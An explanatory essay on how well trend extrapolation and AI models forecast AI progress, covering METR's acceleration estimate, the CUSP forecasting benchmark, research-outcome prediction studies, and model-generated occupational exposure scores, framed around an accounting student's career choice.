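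METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

The speed-up falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Changing other details of the analysis gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

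Outsiders can't verify the central conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and have to take it largely on trust. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR took no payment from Anthropic, which is some reason to trust its judgment.

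The effect on the student's forecast depends on how the rate of progress changes next. Suppose AI is now progressing at twice its old rate. If the rate falls back to its old level, the next four years will bring four years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the rate stays doubled, they will bring eight years' worth. If it doubles again every year, they will bring 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 years' worth.

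Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But METR also reported that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

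A steeper curve can also have more ordinary causes. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists several possible reasons why Anthropic's Claude Mythos did unusually well in spring 2026. Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, or it might have made a one-off jump in computing power (Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model). Models might also be learning general skills that help with every long task. The first two explanations would make the jump temporary and the third would make it last, but a forecaster can't tell from the scores alone which is right.

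### When a benchmark runs out

A benchmark stops measuring progress once models solve nearly all of it. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified contain errors, so even a perfect programmer might score only 90% to 95%. If models' scores level off in that range, the cause could be errors in the test or limits in the models' abilities.

Time horizons have the same problem, because METR can't measure a 100-hour horizon well if few of its tasks take more than eight hours. That is why the range for Opus 4.6 was so wide. METR has since added much longer tasks, but people rarely have weeks to spend on a timed test, so more of the human times have to be estimates. The title of the update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities" as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

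Very long tasks may also be hard in a different way from short ones. Cotra argues that a job lasting several months is often a collection of jobs lasting a few weeks. If so, an AI system that can reliably do 80 hours of work might handle much larger projects by dividing them among many copies of itself, and the horizon could suddenly grow much faster. She doubts that this will fully work, because people on a long project benefit from understanding the whole project. Most parts of an annual audit are short, for example, but an auditor has to remember in March an odd answer that the client gave in January.

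### Abilities with no trend to extend

Trend curves are least useful for predicting when AI will be able to do things it can't do yet. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test set in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

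In March there was no trend to extrapolate because all the scores were close to zero, where the difference between 0.2% and 0.6% may come from a single lucky run. To get from 1% to 70.3%, the odds of success had to grow more than 200-fold in eight months, compared with fourfold in a year in the bookkeeping example.

Applying the trend from the previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, would still have produced too low a forecast. Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on that version in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. Starting from 1% on the newer test in March and applying the average rate of those 18 months, measured in log-odds, gives a forecast of about 16% for November, even though this calculation uses results that nobody had in March.

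*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that forecasters who extend trends generally underestimate the range of things AI will learn to do. In 2013, the economists Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could only do what programmers could spell out in rules, which machine learning soon disproved. Later that decade, other economists described AI as a machine for making predictions, shortly before it began to write and draw. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, left out programming, mathematics and answering questions about a text.

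Erdil would start from how hard a task is in itself, with the human brain as proof that a machine could do it. He estimates that developers already have enough computing power to match a brain and lack only a good enough learning algorithm. Evolution produced one using at most 10⁴⁵ arithmetic operations, while developers have used up to about 10³⁰ in total. Erdil assumes that developers are equally likely to succeed within each factor of ten between these totals. He expects total computing to grow 1,000-fold by 2030, which covers three of the 15 factors of ten, or 20%. He halves this to allow for errors in the model and gets a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, although he thinks the true chance is significantly higher.

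This method can give an answer where no trend exists, but the answer depends almost entirely on the assumed range, and nobody can check it against a series of past forecasts. The method also gives no date for any particular task, such as auditing a small company.

AI may improve more slowly at some parts of accounting than at programming. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI as part of its new tests of judgment, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because software can check the answers, but they can't easily do this for work where success is vague or takes years to show.

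Reconciling a bank account resembles the programming problems, since the totals either match or don't. Auditors also have to decide whether a struggling company will survive the next 12 months, which is closer to METR's tests of judgment. A single curve for "accounting" would hide this difference. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, but warns that these mostly cover programming and mathematics, so the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

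### Reasons to use trends anyway

Despite all this, trends are probably the best place to start. Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, which now include much of a junior accountant's work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes how people use METR's measure, but reports that the AI Futures Project, which forecasts very rapid progress, called the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

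The record also gives little reason to think intuition does better. The survey's worst benchmark forecast was on Cybench, where many people had ignored the trend. Greenblatt allowed for a jump that didn't happen, while Cotra allowed for a small acceleration and soon found it too small. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were also about as accurate as those who expected it later, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

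A forecast based on a trend is also easy to check. If a chatbot tells the student that AI will be able to audit a small company by 2028, the student can ask what starting horizon, doubling time and allowance for real work being harder than a benchmark it assumed, and then change any of them. In the example above, adding the allowance moved the date by three years at the slower rate. Changing the doubling time moved it by about one year without the allowance and by two and a half years with it.

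## Testing whether models foresee later advances in AI

Nobody publishes a yearly score for how well AI systems audit small companies, so there is no trend to extrapolate. If the student asks when AI will be able to run such an audit, the chatbot will probably answer from a general impression of how fast AI is improving. Researchers can test that impression by asking a model to predict advances made after its training cutoff and comparing its predictions with what happened.

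Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined whether models foresee later advances on a large scale in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. Their test, CUSP, covers 4,760 scientific results that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026 in eight fields, including 1,141 in AI. The AI results come from lists of widely read papers and records of the best benchmark scores, and the rest come from the journals *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*.

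A language model turned each result into up to four kinds of question. In one result, from December 2025, compounds made morphine and fentanyl relieve pain better in mice without worsening the drugs' side effects on breathing and the heart. The yes-or-no question was whether researchers would show this by December 2025. GPT-5.4 answered no, because such a narrow finding seemed unlikely by then. The multiple-choice question listed four ways to get the effect, and GPT-5.4 picked a wrong one. For the date question, it answered November 2029, almost four years late. For the free-response question, it had to propose its own method, which another model graded.

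Many yes-or-no questions also have an altered version, with a higher figure or an extra condition, whose answer is supposed to be no. Without these versions, a model could get every yes-or-no question right by always answering yes.

### Good at how, poor at whether and when

The table shows how well six models predicted results from after their own training cutoffs. Guessing would score 50% on the yes-or-no questions and 25% on the multiple-choice ones.

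| Model | Yes or no | Multiple choice | Free response (out of 10) | Median date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.1% | 79.2% | 5.0 | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 69.9% | 4.0 | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48.0% | 58.9% | 4.2 | 10 months late |
| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 53.0% | 3.3 | 26 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.6% | 46.6% | 3.9 | 12 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 3.5 | 4 months late |

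The models were fairly good at picking the approach that would work, and the newest model was the best. They did about as well as chance at predicting whether an advance would happen at all. They were also overconfident. GPT-5.4's average confidence across all the yes-or-no questions was 70%, but it was right half the time.

Much of the models' answering reflected a general tendency to say yes or no. Llama 3.3 answered yes to nearly everything, so it got 93% of the original questions right but only 9% of the altered ones. GPT-OSS-20B tended to answer no, and got 18% of the original questions and 78% of the altered ones right. If the student asks two chatbots whether AI will audit small companies by 2030 and gets a yes and a no, the models may just differ in this tendency. One way to check is to ask the chatbot that answered yes about something much harder, such as whether AI will audit multinational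 banks by 2030. If it answers yes again, it probably based neither answer on much analysis of the question.

Newer models gave more detailed free-response answers, but those answers weren't much closer to what researchers went on to do. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the specificity score rose from 2.9 to 6.2 out of 10, while the score for matching the real method rose from 2.2 to 3.3. These scores are rough, since the AI judge's grades correlated with human graders' at only 0.34. Still, a chatbot's detailed account of how AI will take over auditing isn't necessarily more likely to be right than a vague one.

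Every model's dates were too late on average, but the models timed AI better than any other field. Wu and colleagues scored each date as

e^(−0.1d),

where d is the error in months, so an exact answer scores 1 and an error of one year scores 0.30. The six models averaged 0.46 on AI and between 0.19 and 0.29 on the other main fields. Those are the scores for errors of about 8 months and 13 to 17 months. AI may be easier to time because many of its advances are higher scores on familiar benchmarks.

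Wu and colleagues also wrote questions about events that had not yet happened. For one question, the models had to predict when a system would reach 83% on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld-Verified, where the best score in April 2026 was 79.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than every model had predicted.

### Why good forecasts can look late

CUSP scores predicted dates using only results that had happened by March 2026. That alone can make a good forecaster's predictions look late, so late predictions on CUSP don't necessarily show that chatbots expect AI to progress too slowly.

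Suppose 100 possible advances are each equally likely to arrive in any month from January 2025 to December 2028. A forecaster who knows this and has to name one date for each should name the midpoint, the end of 2026. By the end of March 2026, 15 of the 48 months have passed and about 31 of the advances have arrived, on average in mid-August 2025. If a test includes only those 31, the forecaster looks late every time, by an average of more than 16 months, even though no other method of picking dates would have done better on the full 100.

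That average error is as large as most of the models' average errors. The late dates therefore can't show how much of the error is bias, though this doesn't prove that the models' dates were sensible. A fair test would have to include advances that people expected but that still haven't happened.

The OSWorld-Verified question avoids part of this problem, because nobody knew the answer when the models gave their dates. However, questions about future events are settled sooner when the event comes early. Extrapolating the benchmark's own trend would also have given too late a date. The best OSWorld score at the end of 2025 was 72.6%, according to the forecasting results described earlier. If that figure is comparable, the odds of success grew by a factor of about 1.5 in three and a half months. At that rate, the score would have reached 83% in June, a month after it actually did. The record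 jumps when companies release new models, so an error of a month or two means little.

Wu and colleagues compared the models with a simple rule that always gave the same date, the average date of the results that came after the model's cutoff. The rule easily beat GPT-5.4, scoring 0.86 to its 0.27. But the rule relied on hindsight, because nobody making a forecast at GPT-5.4's cutoff in August 2025 could have known that the last results in the study would come from March 2026. Anyone who did know could name the middle of those seven months and never be far off.

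Luck also helped Llama 3.3, which had the best date score (0.50) despite being the worst at multiple choice. Its answers clustered around mid-2025, near the middle of the period that CUSP covers.

A better method is to ask forecasters to predict the score on a fixed date, since a forecast can then be too high as easily as too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest of this kind for human forecasters that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt started in 2021. They expected the best score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, to rise from 44% to 57.1%, but it rose to 67.5%. This is better evidence than the dates in CUSP that forecasters expect progress to be slower than it is, although it concerns people and covers only a couple of benchmarks.

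CUSP also includes some questions like this. In April 2026 the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, was 56.8% without tools. GPT-5.4 forecast 63% for October 2026, 72% for April 2027 and 74% for October 2027. DeepSeek R1 forecast 59%, 64% and 62% for the same dates, and the last two can't both be right because a record can't fall. The student can run the same check today by asking a chatbot, in separate conversations, how likely AI is to manage an audit by 2028, by 2030 and by 2032. If the probability for 2032 is lower than the one for 2030, the chatbot's forecasts are inconsistent.

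### What the yes-or-no questions measure

The models' near-chance accuracy on yes-or-no questions may have little to do with foresight. One question was whether a method would, by October 2025, block electromagnetic interference by about 70 decibels with a film one micrometer thick and by about 80 decibels with a slightly thicker one. The altered version changed the figures to 75 and 85. The correct answer is yes for the original and no for the altered version, but hardly anyone could have known in advance that researchers would reach 70 decibels and not 75. A sensible forecaster would give both versions nearly the same probability, answer both the same way and get one of them right.

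Models did not do much better on results from before their training cutoffs, which they may have read about, than on later ones. They should have if the questions measured foresight. GPT-5.4 got 50.3% right before its cutoff and 49.1% after it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B did slightly better on results from after their cutoffs. In a separate test on 500 results, Wu and colleagues let GPT-5.4 search the whole web, where it could find the original paper, but it got only 60% right. In one case, it found the right paper about metal catalysts but overlooked that the altered version added a condition that the particles be smaller than two nanometers.

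Some of the official answers may also be wrong. The question writers treated an altered claim as false when the paper's summary didn't support it, but another paper could have shown the claim to be true.

The models did better on the questions closest to the student's. In the AI benchmarks category, they averaged 64%, with individual models between 58% and 72%. A typical question was whether an AI system would score at least 90% on a programming test by a given month. The category has only about 59 questions, and it was the models' best out of many about AI, so part of its lead is probably luck. But past benchmark scores form a trend, which models could plausibly use to make forecasts.

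### People, search and scaffolds

To check whether the models did poorly because nobody could have answered these questions, Wu and colleagues gave people and a model the same background material for 100 results in AI. People got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right, and the model got 52.5%. On multiple-choice questions, people got 67% right and the model got 40%. People also predicted dates more accurately.

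The model was GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023 and which had the latest dates of all six. In the main test, GPT-5.4 answered 82% of the multiple-choice questions on AI correctly. The questions and conditions were not the same, but it is far from clear that people would have beaten GPT-5.4. The people also answered after many of the results had come out. They were told to skip any result they recognized, but someone who has used AI in 2026 knows roughly what it could do in 2025, even without reading a particular paper. The comparison shows that someone living in 2026 had some chance of answering the questions correctly, but it doesn't show that people foresaw the advances.

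Search limited to material from before the cutoff helped the models only a little. On results published after the cutoff, it raised GPT-5.4's date score from 0.24 to 0.31, while unrestricted search raised it to 0.75. Wu and colleagues call the second increase a "forecasting gap" and treat it as a weakness in the models, but even a perfect forecaster would score higher with unrestricted search because it could look up the publication date.

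Wu and colleagues tested the models without the kind of scaffold that let AI match superforecasters on ForecastBench. This was reasonable because they wanted to test the models themselves, but the results are a better guide to an ordinary chat reply than to the best available system. The models are also several generations old, and nobody seems to have published CUSP results for the leading models of late 2026.

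CUSP therefore gives good evidence that models are better at recognizing workable approaches than at coming up with the ones researchers will use, and that their yes-or-no answers depend heavily on answering habits. It gives only weak evidence that they underestimate how fast AI will advance.

### Estimating scores on tests that nobody has run

Some researchers have tried the more modest task of predicting how an AI system will do on a new test. For *Look Before You Leap*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) collected 2,290 published results and described each experiment without naming the dataset or giving any of the numbers. A model then had to predict each score on a scale from 0 to 100.

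In one case, GPT-4.1 had to choose a method for solving equations that looked harder than they were. The predicting model forecast a score of 32%, on the grounds that GPT-4.1 would get no hints and that language models often fail on misleadingly worded mathematics problems. The actual score was 21.7%.

GPT-5's score predictions were off by an average of 14.6 points on papers from 2025, which came out after its training cutoff. A baseline that always predicted the average score was off by 23.0 points. GPT-5's average error fell to 9.9 points on the accuracy predictions it was most confident about. The other models tested, from the open-weight Qwen family, did little better than the baseline.

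A forecast with an error of 14.6 points is still useful for some decisions. If GPT-5 predicts 30% for reconciling messy bank records, the student can be fairly sure that AI isn't yet reliable at it. If it predicts 60%, the real figure could easily be 45% or 75%, and an accounting firm would treat those results very differently. The study also covered how existing systems perform on new tests, which concerns their present capabilities.

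### Predicting how a newer system will do

The student's question is about systems that don't exist yet. The closest published test is probably the one in Shan, Yang and Zhao's *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026). They gave Claude Opus 5.5 an AI system's name, developer and release date, along with a few sample questions from a benchmark, and asked it to estimate the system's score. Some of the systems came out after Opus 5.5's training cutoff in June 2026, so it had never read about them.

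The models' estimates were good for older systems. When asked which of two such systems scored higher, Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon were each right 77% to 80% of the time, compared with 64% for always picking the newer system. Nearly all of this ability came from the systems' names, since Opus 5.5 did as well with the names alone as with the full descriptions.

Much of the advantage disappeared for systems released after the cutoff. On a public table of scores from Epoch AI, Opus 5.5's lead over the release-date rule fell from 16 points to 8. The remaining 8 points came from ranking Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems against everyone else's. Within each of those two groups, Opus 5.5 did no better than the release-date rule, so its lead reflected knowledge of which companies tend to be ahead, not of how good their next models would be.

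An older model, GPT-4.1, shows the same drop over a longer period. It beat the release-date rule by 21 points for systems released before its June 2024 cutoff, but did 4 points worse than the rule for later ones.

Ranking systems is also easier than estimating their scores. In a pilot with 13 cases from June 2026 onward, Opus 5.5's typical error was 30 points, while always answering 50% would have given an error of 32. On one large set of older cases, its typical error was 13 points, compared with 25 for always answering 50%. The pilot is too small to be conclusive, but its result is consistent with the others.

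Shan and colleagues found that they could rank the newer systems better by using the systems' published scores on other benchmarks. This method picked the right system 83% of the time. A chatbot that searches for a new model's test results should therefore give the student a better answer than one that goes by the model's name. The models of 2030 don't have names or scores yet, so a chatbot may have to forecast mostly from the trend that newer models are better.

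### Picking the research idea that will work

A model that could tell which research ideas will succeed might foresee advances before anyone publishes them. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability with 1,585 pairs of ideas from conference papers. For each pair, the model had to pick the idea that had done better on a set of benchmarks.

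GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time with help from a literature search, and other leading models of the time did about as well. Wen and colleagues call this no better than guessing. That may be slightly harsh, because they presented each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the winner both times. Two independent random guesses would both be right only 25% of the time.

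GPT-4.1 improved a lot after Wen and colleagues trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs, getting 77% right. On 45 pairs about language models, the trained system got 29 right and a majority vote of five experts got 22. The difference could be partly luck, but the experts showed no sign that they could do this well.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) followed up with a larger set of 11,488 pairs of research ideas. The trained model, which is small enough to run on a single good computer, scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The ideas used for training and testing came from the same years, so, unlike Wen and colleagues' system, the model didn't have to predict later research from earlier research. Both studies suggest that papers contain signs of what works, and that a general-purpose chatbot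 doesn't fully use them.

Newer models do better without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose and run 288 changes to machine-learning programs, then had five leading models predict the effect of each change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted 82% of the time whether a change would help or hurt. Its predictions explained about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). The models did not favor their own ideas, unlike some models that judge finished work.

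Bansal and colleagues also report that all five models underestimated how much the changes would matter. They fitted a line to the predicted score changes as a function of the actual ones, and the slope for Opus 5.5 was 0.61. When a change improved the score by 2 units, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2.

This has the same flaw as the late dates in CUSP, because it starts from what happened and looks back at the forecast. A forecaster who can foresee only half of what determines the results ought to predict smaller changes than the ones that occur. If predictions are right on average at every size, the slope of this line equals R², which here would be 0.49. Opus 5.5's slope was steeper than that. Someone using the forecasts needs the opposite line, which shows the actual change for a given prediction, and its slope is

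R² / 0.61 = 0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80.

For each unit of change that Opus 5.5 predicted, the actual change was only about 0.8 units. For the other four models, it was 0.62 to 0.72 units. A user who took any of the five models' predictions at face value would therefore expect too much change.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 experiment records and found that models ranked new experiments clearly better when given knowledge drawn from earlier ones. Providing this knowledge could help more than switching models or having a model reason for longer.

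Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, tested models without a list of options. Each model read the recent papers on a topic and predicted five ideas that researchers would pursue in the next few months. When the models worked from a summary of the papers, in 76% of cases at least one of GPT-4.1's five ideas turned up later, compared with 95% for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. Qwen's forecasts were also broader, and Li and colleagues couldn't say how much of its lead came from that. A prediction as broad as "AI will change how auditors work" would score very well on a test like this but wouldn't help the student.

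### Forecasts of general AI

Some researchers have asked models about the arrival of human-level AI rather than about particular advances. In July 2024, Davide, Torre and colleagues had 16 leading models estimate the chance of artificial general intelligence by the end of 2030 (*AI Predicts AGI*). They defined it as AI that can learn and work across a wide range of tasks about as well as a human, and listed conditions that would have to hold, one of which involved an AI system winning a journalism prize. Reka-Core gave the lowest estimate, 3%, and GPT-4o the highest, 47.6%. The median was 12.5%.

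Davide and colleagues point out that the models' estimate for 2030 is close to one from a survey in which AI researchers put the chance at 10% by 2027. But the researchers' estimate for 2030 would be at least 10% and presumably higher, so the two match less closely than they appear to. The models may also have been repeating results from surveys like this one.

The models then graded one another's forecasts and largely agreed on the grades. Their agreement doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, which nobody can check before the end of 2030. The models are now far out of date, so the study is mainly of historical interest. Its most useful result for the student may be how much the forecasts differed. A student who asked in 2024 would have got about even odds of general AI by graduation from GPT-4o and very low odds from Reka-Core.

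### Too optimistic now, perhaps too slow later

Experiments by Barkan and colleagues and by Kaddour and colleagues found that models overestimate their chances of succeeding at a task they are given. Weaker evidence suggests that models underestimate later advances. A chatbot could make both errors, because a forecast can be wrong about AI's current abilities and also about how fast they will improve. Here is an invented example about closing a small firm's books.

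| | December 2026 | December 2028 | December 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's estimate of AI's success rate | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| Actual success rate | 40% | 78% | 95% |

The chatbot's estimate is 30 points too high today, happens to be correct around September 2028, and is 15 points too low once the student has graduated.

The two errors could also have the same cause. Suppose a model can't distinguish easy things from hard ones, so it gives everything a 60% chance. That estimate would be 25 points too high on programming tasks where the model succeeds 35% of the time, and 40 points too low on a list of advances that all happened. CUSP's dates come from a list like that, so the choice of questions may explain some of the apparent contrast.

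If models do overestimate their success on particular tasks and underestimate later advances in AI, the two errors may have different causes. A model given a particular task can usually produce a plausible way to do it, but may miss what will go wrong. When it forecasts AI in 2030, it may rely more on text by people who underestimated AI, and on a general assumption that the world changes slowly. This is a guess, and nobody has tested it by measuring both errors in the same models on the same tasks.

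The errors would harm different people. Someone applying for bookkeeping jobs this winter may hear that AI already does the work and give up on jobs firms are still trying to fill. The first-year student is more exposed to the second error. If the chatbot says audits of small companies are safe until the late 2030s, the student may spend four years preparing mainly for work that AI can do by graduation.

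The student also can't correct both errors with a single discount. In the example, suppose the student learns that chatbots exaggerate and replaces the 70% with the measured 40%, but keeps the chatbot's slow rate of improvement. At that rate, the odds of success grow by a factor of 1.7 in four years, which raises 40% to only 53%. The forecast for 2030 is then 42 points too low, compared with 15 before the correction.

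## Converting AI abilities into a rating for an occupation

Accountants do dozens of things besides reconciling bank accounts, so the student can't predict what will happen to the occupation just from a forecast that AI will reconcile accounts by 2028. Researchers rate an occupation by splitting it into tasks, judging whether AI would help with each one, and combining the answers into an exposure score. If a chatbot rates accountants as "72% exposed", it is probably repeating one of these scores or producing its own in a similar way.

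### Rating a job task by task

The tasks usually come from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes about 1,000 occupations. One of its tasks for accountants and auditors, as quoted by the website Collab365, is to "establish tables of accounts and assign entries to proper accounts".

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, wrote the rating rules that most later studies use. The rater imagines a worker of average skill who has a laptop and OpenAI's best language model, and asks whether AI would at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. Quality counts as equal if whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that AI had helped. The rater then chooses one of four labels:

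- E0: AI would not halve the time.
- E1: A chatbot alone would halve it.
- E2: A chatbot alone would not, but it is easy to imagine software built on the model that would.
- E3: The model would halve the time if it could also read and create images.

The study counts E3 as E2. It then calculates three scores for each occupation from the shares of tasks with each label:

α = E1, β = E1 + 0.5 × E2, ζ = E1 + E2.

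The lowest score, α, counts only what a chatbot can do alone, while ζ also counts what it could do with any software that raters could imagine. Most researchers use β, which gives those additional abilities half weight because someone still has to build and install the software. Tasks that O*NET calls "core" count twice as much as "supplemental" ones.

Here are five accounting tasks, with invented weights and with labels that follow the 2023 rules.

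| Task | Weight | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign entries to the proper accounts | 2 | E2 | needs software connected to the ledger |
| Draft a letter explaining a tax rule | 2 | E1 | a chatbot can write it |
| Summarize a 60-page lease | 2 | E2 | the rules assume a model that reads only 2,000 words |
| Read totals from scanned receipts | 1 | E3 | needs a system that reads images |
| Count stock in a warehouse | 1 | E0 | someone has to be there |

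The weights add up to 8. E1 has a weight of 2, and E2 and E3 have a combined weight of 5, so α is 2/8 = 25%, β is (2 + 2.5)/8 ≈ 56%, and ζ is 7/8 ≈ 88%. A chatbot could quote any of the three as "the share of accounting exposed to AI".

Eloundou and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 apply the rules. Averaged over all occupations, β was 30% according to the people and 34% according to GPT-4. GPT-4 gave accountants and auditors a ζ of 100%, meaning it judged that a chatbot, or software built on one, could halve the time needed for every task in the job. The scores don't distinguish between helping workers and replacing them, so this rating doesn't mean AI could replace accountants. The weights also reflect little about how workers spend their time, and barbers were rated as surprisingly exposed.

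People and GPT-4 agreed on 81% of tasks about whether a chatbot alone was enough (α), but they would have agreed on about 75% by chance, since each gave the E1 label to only about 15% of tasks. The published figures imply that GPT-4 gave an E1 to only about a third of the tasks that people had labeled E1. The human raters were the researchers themselves and contractors who knew OpenAI's models well, not experts on the jobs, and the study treats neither set of ratings as the truth.

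Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Exposure Scores* that research aimed at policymakers still relies on these ratings, often without mentioning the limitations listed in the original paper. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a November study of working conditions, uses GPT-4's β as its main measure of exposure to language models.

### Different models, different ratings

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the same tasks and rules to three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between raters was as low as 57%. Switching models also changed an estimate of AI's effect on employment in US counties from negative and significant to positive and insignificant.

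Reports of this study differ on what its most quoted range measures. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, between 14% and 51% of the average job's tasks could be affected, depending on the model, and between 3% and 51% of occupations are at high risk. But Yin's own article, IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), gives 14% to 51% as the share of occupations with "high direct exposure". The Financial Times newsletter *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* also describes roughly that range as a share of jobs. The university's version is probably right, because the paper's abstract reports a 3.6-fold difference in mean exposure, which matches the ratio of 51 to 14. The range for high-risk occupations is much wider, at 17-fold.

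Accountants were among the occupations the models disagreed about most. Claude 4.5 rated them highly exposed, and Gemini 2.5 much less so. Economists' exposure rating was about 10% from the original GPT-4, just over 50% from GPT-5 and 80% from Claude, according to the Financial Times. A student choosing between accounting and economics could get a different warning from each chatbot.

Ordinary chat answers vary too. A journalist asked four chatbots which jobs AI was most likely to replace next for Tom's Guide's *I asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity to rank the 10 jobs*. All four listed customer service representatives, but only three listed bookkeeping or accounting clerks. Claude left them out, although an earlier Claude model had given accountants the high rating. Clerks and accountants are different occupations, and the journalist reports only one list from each chatbot, so the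 difference may not mean much.

Other researchers have found more agreement among models, at least about how occupations rank. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine models rate 44 work activities in each of 25 groups of British occupations. The correlation between any two models' rankings of jobs was between 0.74 and 0.92. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of Chinese job advertisements, fourteen models also agreed well on exposure, with a reliability of 0.81 for a single model (1 would be perfect agreement). Yin, by contrast, says her models' rankings barely correlate.

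The format of the questions may explain some of this conflict. Henseke and colleagues let each model divide its probability among the labels, so a model could give E1 and E2 50% each. The original rules require a single label, so two models with nearly the same probabilities can give different labels. Broad activities and large occupational groups probably also smooth out disagreements about particular tasks.

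Even in the British study, the models disagreed widely about how exposed jobs are. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%. Cutoffs like this exaggerate differences. If one model scores ten occupations from 0.41 to 0.50 and another scores each of them 0.1 higher, the rankings are identical, but the first model puts no occupation above 0.5 and the second puts all ten there. Asking a chatbot whether accounting is more exposed than nursing is therefore likely to give a more stable answer than asking what percentage of accounting is exposed.

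### Why the models disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from vague wording. Raters have to decide what software is "easy to imagine" and what counts as equal quality. In the example above, a model might label assigning entries E1 instead of E2, on the assumption that a chatbot can already open the company's ledger. That change alone raises α from 25% to 50% and β from 56% to 69%.

Eloundou and colleagues found that people and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating certain tasks. Some, such as negotiations, would require many people to change their habits. Others involve a rule or custom that calls for human judgment, or can already be done by other software. An audit includes all three kinds: meetings with the client, an opinion that a qualified person has to sign, and calculations that accounting software did long before chatbots, so it isn't surprising that models' ratings of accountants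 differ.

Models may also base their ratings on different AI systems. The 2023 rules describe a system that can read about 2,000 words at a time and lacks recent facts. A newer model may rate that system, as instructed, or may rate current AI instead. GPT-5's ratings were about twice as high as GPT-4's on average, and Yin attributes some of the increase to newer models having information about newer abilities.

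Higher scores from a newer model may partly reflect real progress in AI, but they don't show how much. Yin and colleagues warn that repeating the old ratings with a new model mixes changes in AI with a change of rater. Having the new model rate both the 2023 tools and today's could separate the two. Suppose GPT-4 rated accounting at 30% with the 2023 tools, while a new model rates it at 45% with the same tools and 60% with today's. Then 15 points of the increase come from changing the rater, and 15 from the new model's estimate of progress in AI.

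Models also seem to differ in their estimates of what AI can do. Claude rated jobs from chief executive to factory supervisor as highly exposed because it assigned high confidence to AI's ability to manage people, while Gemini rated the same jobs very low. Lund and colleagues note that ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. Training text could be one cause. Business Today's *Which jobs are most exposed to AI?* (2026) gives the example of financial analysts, who use AI a lot. Later models trained on text about this may rate the job as more exposed.

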